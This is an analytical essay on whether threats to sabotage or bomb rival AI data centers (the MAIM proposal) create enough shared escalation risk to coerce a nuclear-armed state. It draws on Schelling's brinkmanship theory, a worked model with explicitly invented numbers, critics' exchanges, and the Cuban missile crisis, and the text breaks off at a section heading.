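# Whether strikes on AI data centers carry enough escalation risk to coerce a rival

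## What Schelling's mechanism needs in order to work

Brinkmanship means coercing a rival by deliberately raising a risk of war that both sides share. Coercion is the use of threats to keep another state from acting (deterrence) or to make it act or desist (compellence). The theory of brinkmanship took shape during the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after absorbing a first attack, and strategists had to explain how either could still put pressure on its opponent. Most later writers start from the explanation that the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) gave in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. A state can start a process that might slip out of both sides' control, then leave it to the rival to stop it by giving way.

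Since 2025 several authors have proposed that states deter nuclear-armed rivals from seeking dominance in artificial intelligence by threatening to disable their AI projects. The proposal is best known as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). States would carry out the threat through sabotage (covert damage by cyber attack or by agents on the spot) or through strikes with missiles, bombs or drones. They would target compute, meaning the chips on which developers train and run AI systems and the data centers that house them. A data center is a large industrial building, usually a long way from any missile silo. An attack on one would create the danger Schelling described only if it met the conditions his mechanism requires.

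### Why a plain threat of nuclear war is hard to believe

Suppose a government wants to stop a rival from doing something harmful but survivable. It could threaten to launch its nuclear weapons if the rival goes ahead. The rival's own nuclear weapons would survive the attack, so carrying out the threat would be suicide, and both governments know it.

Schelling's mechanism depends heavily on how much the threatening government has at stake. *Arms and Influence* (1966) contrasts two British decisions. When Churchill said that the British would fight on the beaches, nobody thought he had needed to calculate whether this was the right policy. Declaring war on Germany over Poland, however, was a policy choice, and a threat to make such a choice needs something to back it up. Schelling observed that many territories are not worth a war, especially one that can get out of hand. Stopping a rival's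 AI project is closer to defending Poland than to defending Britain itself, unless the threatening government has convinced itself that its own survival depends on stopping the project.

One remedy is for a government to give up the ability to stay out of a war. American troops in Europe served as a "trip wire" meant to convince Moscow that a war there would involve the United States whether or not Washington wanted it to. Without such an arrangement, a government can say only that it *may* act, which admits that it still has a choice. The rival will then guess whether the government will act. If the rival expects no response, goes ahead, and nothing happens, it learns that it guessed right.

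### A risk that neither side fully controls

Schelling argued that a threat that only "may" be carried out can still work if part of the decision is outside the threatener's control. He called this the threat that leaves something to chance, in which the threatener says "I may or may not, and even I can't be altogether sure." He defined brinkmanship as "the deliberate creation of a recognizable risk of war" that the state creating it does not completely control. He pictured the brink as a curved slope with uneven footing, where two people are roped together and neither can tell how much the next step down raises the risk of a fall.

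Schelling gives the example of two people in a rowing boat. If one wants the other to row, threatening to tip them both into the water is not believable, but rocking the boat is more persuasive, provided it creates a real risk of tipping over. Similarly, a government has to do something that leaves everyone a little less sure that the fighting will stay limited, such as breaching a limit, bringing in a new weapon, or widening the area of fighting. It cannot just announce that it was 2 percent ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7 percent ready today.

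A limited attack therefore threatens the victim with both direct damage and a greater chance of general war. That added chance can matter a great deal to the victim even if the attacker has little hope of winning the limited fight. Threatening a risk of war rather than certain war also gives the attacker some protection if it misjudges its rival. If the rival won't back down, a government that promised certain war must fight or see its threat discredited, whereas one that ran a one-in-twenty risk still has a 95% chance of avoiding war.

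Schelling's mechanism works only if the risk comes in degrees. He imagined a driver whose hitchhiker pulls a gun. The driver floors the accelerator and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. He can make this threat because speeding brings a moderate chance of a crash. If the car were perfectly safe below sixty and certain to skid off the road at sixty, speeding up would give him no leverage. Likewise, an attack on a data center gives the attacker no leverage of this kind if everyone expects nothing to follow except putting out the fire.

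Compellence often means inflicting pain until the other side complies, so the total risk grows the longer compliance takes. Schelling's illustration is a 1 percent risk of enormous disaster for each week of defiance. A government might tolerate that for a month, but over a year the cumulative risk is about 41 percent. Halting a large AI project, and satisfying a suspicious rival that it has stayed halted, would probably take longer than turning a ship around.

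The rival must also believe that yielding will end the danger. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Pauly and McDermott, 2023) illustrates this with President Nixon, who hoped that North Vietnam would concede if it thought him capable of anything. To make this believable, he sent eighteen nuclear-armed bombers toward Soviet airspace in 1969. Hanoi judged that he was manipulating it and did not give way. If Hanoi had believed he was mad, he would have faced a different problem, because a leader who truly cannot control himself may keep punishing a rival that has already complied.

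### Denial, punishment and shared risk

An attack on a project, or the prospect of one, can affect a rival in three ways. The first is denial, which makes the rival's aim unreachable. If the chips are destroyed, the project fails whatever its owners want. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling distinguished this use of force from bargaining. A country that is strong enough relative to its opponent can disarm, disable or shut out that opponent without appealing to its wishes. Denial becomes coercion when the rival expects an enemy to destroy the project and decides not to build it.

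Punishment inflicts harm whether or not the project survives, such as dead staff, ruined buildings and public humiliation. Shared risk exposes both attacker and victim to a war that neither wants. A single missile can do all of this, but only shared risk depends on the danger that the attack will escalate. A government confident that it can wreck the project has good reason to keep the attack as contained as possible.

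Escalation risk is the probability that a limited attack grows into a much larger war, chiefly a nuclear one. When that risk comes from the target's deliberate retaliation, it deters the attacker more than the target. Suppose that state A destroys a data center in state B, and B's leaders calmly consider their options and destroy one of A's in return. That reply harms A, so A will be less willing to strike if it foresees it. B has little to fear from the reply, because B's own leaders decide whether it happens.

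Fear of war puts pressure on B only if B's leaders doubt they could stop the exchange once it began. The danger of retaliation does overlap with the danger of an exchange that neither side can stop. Schelling wrote that a reply in kind to a limited nuclear reprisal might taper off or explode. But taken alone, a forecast that B "would certainly retaliate" is a reason to expect that A will hold back and that B will count on that restraint. The forecast is not evidence that A could coerce B by threatening a strike.

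### Where the chance comes from

Schelling lists many sources of risk, including accidents, false alarms, mechanical failure, panic, madness, mischief, misreading the enemy's intentions, and even correctly recognizing that the enemy has misread one's own. He thought these could matter even when a government was orderly. When an orderly cabinet decides in a hurry, its decision may depend on who is in the room and which studies its staff have finished. Subordinates with delegated authority will not always decide as the president would have.

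Pauly and McDermott sort the sources of risk into accidents, failures of self-control, and failures to control others. Accidents include collisions and misdirected fire, such as the Soviet shooting down of a Korean airliner in 1983. Leaders can make accidents more likely by putting forces on alert or by letting pilots "buzz" enemy aircraft, which Schelling considered the purest real-life example of his idea. Failures of self-control include leaders escalating in panic or rage, or calmly in response to a false alarm. Anger makes people more willing to take risks and more confident of winning, while fear makes them more cautious. After the battleship *Maine* blew up in Havana harbor in 1898, an angry Congress chose a war with Spain that two administrations had tried to avoid.

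Losing control of others can mean that a local commander exceeds his orders or uses authority his superiors delegated in advance. It can also mean that the attacker fully controls its own forces but crosses a line it did not know the enemy had drawn, and the enemy then decides how to respond. The second case best fits a planned strike on a data center, but it is hard to classify as either deliberate retaliation or uncontrolled escalation. The attacker is taking a gamble because it cannot be sure what the enemy will choose. The enemy faces a gamble too only if its leaders cannot be sure how they will react or what the attacker will do next.

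Pauly and McDermott disagree with Schelling mainly about the role of chance. In their reading, he and most of his successors assumed that brinkmanship works by taking the final decision away from human beings. They reply that, short of an automatic doomsday machine, somebody must still choose to launch, even after an accident. Leaders can usually decide whether to escalate further, and the leverage comes from uncertainty about how a humiliated or frightened leader will decide. If they are right, a strike can be dangerous without setting off a chain of mechanical mishaps, as long as it leaves the choice to people neither side trusts to stay calm. But anger at the strike also makes the target less likely to yield, so a strike could raise the danger of war and fail as coercion.

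The opening event need not be nuclear. Pauly and McDermott built their account for crises between states whose nuclear forces can survive a first strike, but the opening event can be any disruptive act that makes fighting between those states more likely. An attack on a data center could qualify. They also describe a skeptical view, which holds that leaders in real crises try to keep control, so threats that leave something to chance are rare. Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser, for example, speak of a "brinkmanship myth". Pauly and McDermott answer that skeptics look for evidence in the wrong place, because chance is present even when leaders are making choices. Their answer is fair as a claim about what could happen, but it leaves open how much risk a particular attack adds.

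Robert Powell, who did the most to turn Schelling's idea into formal models, distinguished sharply between controlled and uncontrolled escalation. Pauly and McDermott describe two models from his 1985 work. The risk model applies when escalation is uncontrolled. Each side holds out as the danger rises, and the less resolved side gives up first. The punishment model applies when leaders control each step and inflict limited harm. Powell argued that the punishment model applies once both sides have invulnerable nuclear forces, because neither then gains by striking first. A rational leader therefore never takes the last step, and limited options stay limited. Chance could then enter only through accident or irrationality.

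In a 1990 book, Powell modeled what Pauly and McDermott call "autonomous" risk, the danger that comes from merely being in a crisis and grows as the crisis continues. Pauly and McDermott object that leaders also create risks on purpose and have to decide how to respond to each incident. The objection is sound as psychology, but Powell's distinction is still useful for analyzing attacks on compute. If both governments can choose every step of an exchange of strikes and stop when they like, the exchange fits the punishment model, however alarming it looks from outside.

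### A worked example with invented numbers

Schelling showed that the risk in a threat must be high enough to make the target comply but low enough for the threatener to accept. In his simplest version, the target gains 1 by defying the threat and loses X if the threatener carries it out, which happens with probability p. The target does better to comply once pX exceeds 1 − p, or equivalently once p exceeds 1/(1 + X). But the threat may also be carried out by accident after the target complies, with probability ap. The threatener gains 1 from compliance and loses Y in an accident, so the threat is worth making only if p is below 1/(a(1 + Y)). Schelling noted that, depending on the values of X, Y and a, there may be no p that meets both conditions.

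The same reasoning fits an attack on an AI project. All the numbers below are invented, and only the relations between them matter.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| G | The target's gain if it finishes unmolested | 100 |
| W | The cost of war, the same for each side | 1,000 |
| c | The extra cost to the target of a strike, compared with stopping voluntarily | 10 |
| L | The threatener's loss if the rival finishes | 100 |
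| s | The chance that the threatener carries out its threat | 0.5 at first |
| q | The chance that a strike leads to war | to be found |

Assume that a strike always destroys the project, and count stopping voluntarily as zero. A target that carries on wins G with probability 1 − s. With probability s it suffers a strike, which brings war (cost W) with probability q and otherwise costs c. It yields if

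s(qW + (1 − q)c) > (1 − s)G.

The threatener will strike only if the expected loss from war, qW, is smaller than L, the loss that a strike would prevent. The chance of war, q, must therefore be below L/W, which is 10 percent here. With s at 0.5, the target's condition becomes 990q + 10 > 100, so q must exceed about 9.1 percent. The threat works only if q lies between about 9.1 and 10 percent. No government can estimate the chance of war to within a percentage point, so none could aim for so narrow a range.

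Raising s changes the picture, as the table shows.

| Chance of a strike (s) | Lowest q at which the target yields | Room below the 10% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 14.1% | none |
| 0.5 | 9.1% | 0.9 points |
| 0.6 | 5.7% | 4.3 points |
| 0.7 | 3.3% | 6.7 points |
| 0.8 | 1.5% | 8.5 points |
| 0.9 | 0.1% | 9.9 points |

At s = 0.9, the target has only a one-in-ten chance of finishing. Its expected gain from carrying on falls to 10, and the small cost c, which it bears nine times in ten, offsets 9 of that. Fear of war has to offset only the remaining 1, so most of the pressure on the target comes from denial. When s is above about 0.91, the threat needs no risk of war. When s is below about 0.48, no risk that the threatener would accept is enough to move the target.

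Two changes to the assumptions show how easily the band can disappear. If the target retaliates deliberately, so that the threatener loses 20 whenever a strike does not lead to war, the ceiling drops from 10 to about 8 percent while the floor does not change, and the threat stops working at s = 0.5. If instead a strike only sets the project back, so that the target loses half its gain and the threatener avoids half its loss, the ceiling is 5 percent and the floor at s = 0.5 is about 14 percent. A strike that only delays the project weakens denial and also makes the threatener less willing to risk war.

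The arithmetic treats s and q as fixed and known to both sides. In practice, when one rises the other tends to fall, because a government that thinks a strike is likely to cause war will hesitate to order one, and its rival will notice the hesitation.

### Four tests for a real attack

Nobody can determine q from a historical record. If no war followed an attack, that is weak evidence that the attack was safe. As Schelling argued, a person who survives one round of Russian roulette should not conclude that the game is harmless. How the crisis unfolded is a better guide, and four tests can identify the features that his mechanism depends on.

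When leaders have only minutes or hours to decide, they rely on quick, intuitive judgment, which emotion easily sways. Given weeks, they can check reports, consult and cool down. McDermott (2026) argues that new weapons, including those that use AI, increase time pressure and the danger of misperception. But time pressure depends on the target as well as the weapon's speed, since a missile may take only minutes to reach a building whose loss requires no response for a month.

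How bounded an attack was depends on the number and kind of sites hit, the deaths, and whether the victim could tell where the attack would end. A single raid on an isolated building, with a clear announcement that it is over, gives the victim little reason to fear worse. An open-ended campaign, or a strike that looks like the start of a larger attack, gives the victim much more reason to.

One test is how near the attack came to nuclear forces. It can come near them physically or through entanglement, where nuclear and non-nuclear forces share sites, sensors or networks, so that harm to one damages the other or seems to threaten it. Pauly and McDermott count entanglement as a source of risk, since a conventional attack that degrades a state's nuclear forces may bring a nuclear response. They add that Barry Posen, who developed the argument, allowed that some leaders might overlook such damage.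 The test also covers nuclear alerts and whether the attack approached the nuclear threshold, the point at which a state has declared it would use nuclear weapons or others infer from its conduct that it would.

The signs of how far leaders lost control are clashes that no leader ordered, commanders who exceeded their instructions, false alarms, and decisions that leaders made in anger or panic. The target's perception also matters because Schelling required a *recognizable* risk. A near-disaster that historians uncover thirty years later may have been very dangerous without having coerced anyone at the time.

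## The proposals to disable rival AI projects, and the dispute over their escalation risk

Proposals to bomb data centers go back at least to 2023, when the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an international moratorium on frontier AI development. He wrote that the signatories should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI co-founder Alexandr Wang proposed a theory of great-power deterrence based on similar threats. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Critics have since argued about whether the threats would deter anyone and how dangerous it would be to carry them out.

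### Why a state would attack, and how far it might go

The case for attacking rival AI projects starts from superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restated the case that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. They argue that if only one state had superhuman AI scientists, it could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else, and the resulting missile defenses, drones and cyberweapons might let it defeat even a nuclear-armed rival. The most likely route to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and a small lead quickly becomes too large to close. The developer might also lose control of its AI, which would threaten its allies as well as its enemies. Rivals could not rely on a promise of peaceful use. Hendrycks and Khoja conclude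 that powerful states would see such a project as an imminent threat to their existence.

A government that believed all this would be like the British on the beaches in Schelling's contrast, and others would readily believe its threats. But leaders may not believe it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) point out that a rival might doubt that AI can confer such dominance, that the United States is about to acquire it, or that Washington would use it to destroy other states. They also note that writers differ widely on how likely preventive war is, with Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney gives a probability of about 70 percent that China will expect a superintelligent United States to disempower it. He treats what China would then do as a separate question.

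*Superintelligence Strategy* arranges the possible attacks as an escalation ladder. Espionage comes first, since an attacker has to know what to hit. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists the higher rungs as covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks, strikes on data centers, and broader hostilities that threaten assets unrelated to AI. Abecassis supports climbing gradually because it gives the target chances to back down and lets an attacker who is unsure of the gentler methods find out whether they work.

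Hendrycks and Khoja think states can already carry out such attacks. Frontier data centers are too large and give off too much heat to be built underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

To keep the arrangement stable, the proposal recommends that governments explain their escalation ladders to each other, build data centers far from cities, and allow enough inspection for a rival to distinguish a bid for dominance from a consumer service. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state should avoid hardening its projects in ways a rival could take for a drastic escalation.

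### Advice that reduces shared risk

Each piece of this advice lowers the chance that a strike leads to war, a probability used in the earlier worked example. A strike on a remote building kills fewer people, so it gives the victim less reason for rage. If both sides know the escalation ladder, the victim can more easily recognize a limited attack as limited. Inspection reduces false alarms.

Schelling thought the leverage came from that chance. A government on a ladder can stop at each rung and decide whether to climb further, but his slope had no places to stop. If the advice worked perfectly, a government that threatened a strike could pressure its rival only with the loss of the project itself. It would also find the strike easier to order, which would make the threat to destroy the project more believable. The advice therefore gives up shared risk to strengthen denial.

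Some danger would remain, because the broader hostilities at the top of the ladder have no obvious limit. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), interprets MAIM as relying partly on the risk of uncontrollable escalation. The ladder is also less clear than it looks, because Hendrycks and Khoja want to keep some ambiguity about which projects would provoke sabotage. They note that American generals have indicated they would respond with nuclear force to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and that no rival seems interested in finding out exactly how destructive it would have to be.

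However, an ambiguous red line is not enough for Schelling's purpose, because the attacker still decides whether to attack, even though the target is unsure whether it will.

### Preemption without retaliation

Several critics measured MAIM against mutual assured destruction (MAD), under which each side refrains from a nuclear attack because the other would retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is a form of preemption, in which a state disables a project that looks like an imminent threat. They compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. MAIM's goal is also more modest than MAD's, they say, because it is meant to hold off destabilizing AI projects only for some years, until states can move to a more verifiable arrangement. They argue that MAIM needs neither retaliation nor attribution, since the prospect of sabotage can discourage a developer who will never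 learn who did it.

On this account, MAIM works by denial and does not need shared risk. Anonymous sabotage could hardly produce brinkmanship anyway, because a rival cannot end a shared danger by giving in unless it knows who it is facing and what they want.

The account becomes harder to sustain once a rival presses on. Hendrycks and Khoja then recommend escalating interventions that communicate growing discomfort and a willingness to go further. An attacker who stays anonymous can communicate very little, so it has to reveal itself and risk retaliation. They write that if the rival still continues, states could consider "sober next steps", which they do not define. By then the attacker is threatening more than the loss of a project, and its threat relies partly on fear of where the contest might lead. The comparison with Iran is also of limited use here, because Iran had no nuclear weapons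 to retaliate with.

### What a state loses by stopping

*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, a paper by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr for the research organization RAND, questions whether the threat gives its target any reason to comply. A government loses its program whether it gives in or carries on and suffers an attack. The paper calls these losses "essentially the same" in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A determined government might as well continue and hope that the attack fails or never comes.

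This reasoning is sound if an attack carries no escalation risk and no punishment. Defiance then can't end worse than surrender, so any chance of success makes it worthwhile. Fear of war would change this calculation, because defiance could then end worse than surrender.

Even without that fear, a government loses somewhat less by stopping than by being attacked. If it stops before it builds anything, it saves billions of dollars of hardware. If it stops in exchange for a similar halt by its rival, it also gains some safety, which the victim of an attack does not. These advantages mostly disappear once the data center is built and the rival offers nothing in return.

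Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat can be useful even against a rival that races on. The rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which leaves less for research. If other states tie their threats to the riskiest methods, such as an intelligence recursion, the rival may choose less risky ones. It would also confirm its hostile intentions by ignoring every warning. Hendrycks and Khoja also do not expect any state to pursue dominance at all costs against such resistance. These are good reasons to think that threats of sabotage would slow and redirect a project, but much weaker reasons to think that a government would abandon a project it considered vital.

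### Whether the attacker would dare

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective, including an unmistakable red line, clear warning of an attack, and retaliation that is very likely to succeed. They judge that MAIM lacks four of the seven and are unsure about the other three. Hendrycks and Khoja object that this holds MAIM to the standards of a system built on retaliation.

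Their objection refutes much of the comparison with MAD, but Wildeford and Delaney's more serious worry is that the target could deter the attack. They say the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review declared that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. They expect that a missile strike on a data center would be even more dangerous for China. China's leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. The threat of retaliation by the target could thus prevent MAIM from working, even if MAIM does not rely on retaliation itself.

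Hendrycks and Khoja use the example of the American generals to show that ambiguous threats can deter, but it also supports Wildeford and Delaney on this point. If fear of a nuclear reply keeps rivals from attacking the American power grid, it might also keep them from attacking American data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that a government fighting for survival will accept risks that it would never run just to black out a city. Patell and Guest write that adversaries could decide that protecting their sovereignty is worth a risk of nuclear war. The two sides disagree about how frightened leaders would weigh nuclear war against the loss of sovereignty, and neither offers direct evidence.

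Wildeford and Delaney also describe how the United States could refuse to concede. It could commit in advance to massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, harden those projects, and make their progress hard for others to see. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without close coordination on red lines. Such a commitment would resemble the American trip wire in Cold War Europe. It would discourage an attack, but if one came anyway, American leaders would have less room to respond mildly, which could make war more likely.

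The victim's reaction would depend partly on who seemed to be the aggressor. Wildeford and Delaney observe that people currently regard AI training as normal and legitimate, and missile strikes on data centers as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja regard a bid for dominance as the coercive act and sabotage as self-defense, and they expect norms to shift as officials grasp the stakes. Until norms also shift in the country that is attacked, the public there will see an unprovoked attack on their own soil, which is the kind of event that produces the anger Pauly and McDermott describe.

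### Delay, and the turn toward punishment

In the MIRI essay, Abecassis doubts that an attack could achieve enough, because each available method would probably slow a project without ending it. Developers who discover tampering in a training run can go back to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have affected. A worm aimed at AI chips would have to work on varied hardware run by different operators, who could turn off the power when they noticed it. Hitting enough of the hardware with missiles or drones is also difficult.

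He also cites tabletop exercises in which the teams playing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects covertly. Both projects continued at a reduced pace. He had not yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or even strikes halt AI development in any scenario, though he acknowledges that his sample is limited.

He thinks delay is too little to deter a state that believes world dominance is within reach. The attacker would also have to threaten punishment, either by attacking assets outside AI or by starting general hostilities, and he thinks this would carry a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation. Of the critics' arguments, this one leads most directly to Schelling, because where denial is weak, a coercive threat needs another source of pressure, and shared risk could supply it. But an attack that brings only delay also gives the attacker less reason to run that risk,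 as in the worked example.

Abecassis also argues that the plan for inspections is circular. Supporters of MAIM want to use the threat of sabotage to obtain transparency, but without transparency a state cannot tell when to carry out the threat. To get around this, a government would have to threaten targets with no clear connection to dangerous AI, which he describes as seemingly unprecedented.

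Hendrycks and Khoja partly answer this by arguing that MAIM has to hold for only some years, so repeated delays might be enough. They write that most projections put the time from the start of a recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave rivals plenty of time to act. They also point to the fragile supply of chips, which limits how fast a victim could rebuild. The two sides disagree partly about how long a strike would set a project back, which will differ between a single raid and a campaign.

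Abecassis would move the red line to an earlier stage, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large data centers. Outsiders could monitor these much more easily than research inside a company. But a government would have to risk war over a danger that was still distant, when its own leaders and public would be least convinced of it.

### Attacks on mistaken intelligence

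MAIM requires each government to know roughly how far its rival has progressed. Arnold argues in the AI Frontiers essay that neither the United States nor China can count on knowing this. Spies and satellites can track chips, compute and data centers, but progress may come from new algorithms, which are hard to detect from outside. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which cost considerably less to develop than comparable American models. Senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Work spread over many laboratories is even harder to monitor, and spying that looks like theft of secrets may raise tensions.

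He describes two errors American analysts might make. They might see China stockpiling chips, conclude that it was surging ahead, and set off a sabotage plan, when the chips were for a national cloud computing service. Or they might miss a new model architecture and fail to respond. If leaders think a breakthrough could take only days, they may feel they cannot wait for better information.

Arnold fears that this could turn into a preemptive spiral, in which each side attacks because it expects the other to attack first. The comparison with nuclear forces is imperfect, because a nuclear first strike might destroy some of the weapons the enemy would use to retaliate, whereas wrecking a rival's data centers would usually leave its missiles, submarines and hackers able to hit the attacker's. Striking first would protect a state's AI project only if the rival's AI was the main weapon, or if the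 rival lost interest in attacking once its project was gone. Fear of losing the race could still push both sides to act early.

Arnold's argument supplies only part of the uncontrolled element that MAIM otherwise lacks. Schelling listed false alarms as a source of risk, but a mistaken judgment about chips directly raises only the risk of an unnecessary strike. It makes nuclear war more likely only if the strike leads to one. Such errors also weaken coercion, because a government that might be attacked even after it has stopped has less reason to stop.

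Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely. They deny that MAIM is to blame, arguing that any race for superintelligence would have the same dangers. They say inspections and clearer escalation ladders would reduce those dangers. They are partly right, because a government that feared a rival's project might attack it even if no one had written a theory of deterrence. But a state that prepares sabotage plans, plants agents and announces its readiness to strike gives its officers more ways to act on a false alarm.

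In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum take a position between the two camps. They argue that a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) would increase nuclear instability, and they list preventive war among the race's catastrophic risks. They define AGI as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in all cognitive domains. If states believe that AGI brings decisive superiority, they have an incentive to fight to keep an adversary from getting it, especially if the adversary cannot credibly promise not to use it for domination.

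Hendrycks and Khoja also trace the danger to the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that carefully crafted deterrence might be better than racing, but they put more weight on international cooperation. They start from a prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing have in mind, in which a state does best by racing alone, next best if nobody races, and worst if only its rival races. A threat of sabotage could make racing alone less attractive than mutual restraint, but it would not reassure a state that its rival's sabotage would stop at enforcing restraint.

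Other writers want to reduce the motive for attack instead of relying on threats. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States find credible ways to show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other states' survival. They admit that a promise binding the United States today may not bind it once AI has made it far stronger, and that its intentions may change with its leaders. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, one of the original RAND critics, proposes mutual restraint and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (2026), David Frelinger and Mazarr's colleague Mueller similarly propose that the United States concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster during the transition to AGI, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

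### A Washington study and a Chinese reply

In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, a study by Jacob Stokes, a former White House official. Stokes supposes that AGI is imminent or already exists and asks how it would affect competition between the United States and China. He argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth, military power and influence, and might fail. If he is right, his argument weakens one of the main premises of MAIM.

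None of the nine recommendations in his executive summary calls for bombing data centers. One is to hold an exercise exploring when and how Washington might step in to keep China from building AGI. Another is to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. A third is to set up diplomatic channels on AI with allies and with China.

Press coverage focused on the use of force. One article, excerpted by the forum user Hotznplotzn, quoted Stokes as saying that conventional munitions could destroy data centers. He reportedly added that bombing "would cross a major threshold" that the two countries had never crossed. This secondhand remark is a sensible warning. He meant something like the first open attack by either country on the other's territory in their modern rivalry, and he did not say that China would respond with nuclear weapons.

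Global Times, a newspaper owned by China's ruling Communist Party, responded with a commentary calling talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It stressed that both countries are nuclear powers and said the meaning of strikes on Chinese data centers needed "no elaboration". It also warned that the global digital order would collapse if governments could label any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a strategic threat. The commentary did not mention Stokes's call for diplomatic channels.

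A newspaper commentary is weak evidence of what China's leaders would do, but it suggests how Chinese media would describe a strike. That description would be very different from the one given by Hendrycks and Khoja, who hope that states will come to accept sabotage as self-defense. The writers also did not say how large China's response would be. Vague references to nuclear status are easy to make and commit Beijing to nothing, but after a real strike they could make a mild response look weak.

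### Two hypotheses about attacks on compute

The disagreement over escalation comes down to two hypotheses.

The first hypothesis, the *bounded-attack hypothesis*, is that attacks on compute are slower, more bounded and further from nuclear forces than Cold War confrontations were. An AI project takes months or years, so an attacker can usually choose when to strike. The victim can also wait, because losing a data center does not endanger its ability to respond a week later. The attack hits particular buildings, which often have few people inside and contain no warheads or launch crews, and the attacker can announce that it has finished. The operation also need not bring large opposing forces into close contact, where a ship's captain or a pilot might start a fight that nobody ordered.

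If this hypothesis is right, the victim's leaders would keep control of their response. They might retaliate severely, but they would do so by choice, and the exchange would fit Powell's punishment model. A threat to attack would then pressure a rival mainly through denial. In real cases, leaders should take days or weeks to respond, choose comparable targets, and keep their nuclear forces at normal readiness. If a contained attack were followed by nuclear alerts or by clashes that leaders had not ordered, that would count against the hypothesis.

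The second is that such attacks hit strategic assets and so reach nuclear thresholds. This *strategic-asset hypothesis* draws on the reasoning behind MAIM. A state would risk striking a rival's project only if it thought the project could decide the balance of power, and the rival may well think the same. The stakes that make the threat believable would also give the victim a powerful reason to retaliate. To cause lasting damage, the attacker might have to hit many data centers, power stations and chip plants, and the victim could mistake the campaign for the start of a general war. If military networks depend on some of the same sites, the attack might also seem to threaten the victim's nuclear forces.

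If this view is right, we would expect hurried decisions, nuclear alerts or explicit nuclear threats, and a widening range of targets as each side tried to stop the other. A calm warning of nuclear retaliation would not be enough to show that a strike can coerce a rival, because it mainly restrains the attacker.

Each hypothesis could hold for different attacks. A month of missile strikes on one country's largest data centers might escalate even if covert tampering with a training run would not. A government could also quickly come to believe that an AI project is decisive, so an attack it would have treated as a damaging insult one year might look like a threat to its survival the next.

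## The Cuban missile crisis as the standard of uncontrolled risk

In October 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was secretly installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President John F. Kennedy demanded that he remove them. Robert Norris (2012) writes in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, an inventory of both sides' nuclear weapons, that historians generally agree the world has never come closer to nuclear war. Neither leader wanted one, but on a single Saturday their forces produced three dangerous incidents that neither had ordered. A strike on a data center would have to create at least a weaker form of this danger to frighten a rival in the way Schelling described.

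### From the first photographs to the last warhead

An American U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites on October 14. Kennedy saw the pictures two days later and spent most of a week debating in secret whether to bomb the sites. He chose a naval blockade, which he called a "quarantine". Times in the table are in Washington time.

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| October 16, 8:45 a.m. | Kennedy sees the photographs |
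| October 22, evening | He announces the quarantine on television |
| October 24 | The quarantine takes effect, and the Strategic Air Command goes to DEFCON 2 |
| October 26 | Khrushchev hints that he will withdraw the missiles if Kennedy promises not to invade Cuba |
| October 27, morning | A second letter from Khrushchev also demands the removal of American missiles from Turkey |
| October 27, about 11:20 a.m. | A Soviet missile destroys a U-2 over Cuba |
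| October 27, about noon | Another U-2 strays into Soviet airspace |
| October 27, 7:45 p.m. | Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, meets the Soviet ambassador |
| October 27, evening | American destroyers force submarine B-59 to the surface |
| October 28 | Khrushchev agrees to withdraw the missiles |
| November 21 | The Strategic Air Command leaves DEFCON 2 |
| December 1 | The last Soviet warheads leave Cuba |

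During the crisis, the Strategic Air Command, which operated America's long-range bombers and land-based missiles, was at DEFCON 2, the alert level one step short of nuclear war. By Norris's count, the command had 2,962 nuclear weapons ready at the alert's peak on November 4. A full American attack would have used about 3,500. The Soviet Union had roughly 42 missiles and 160 bombers that could reach the United States.

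### The warheads that Washington did not know about

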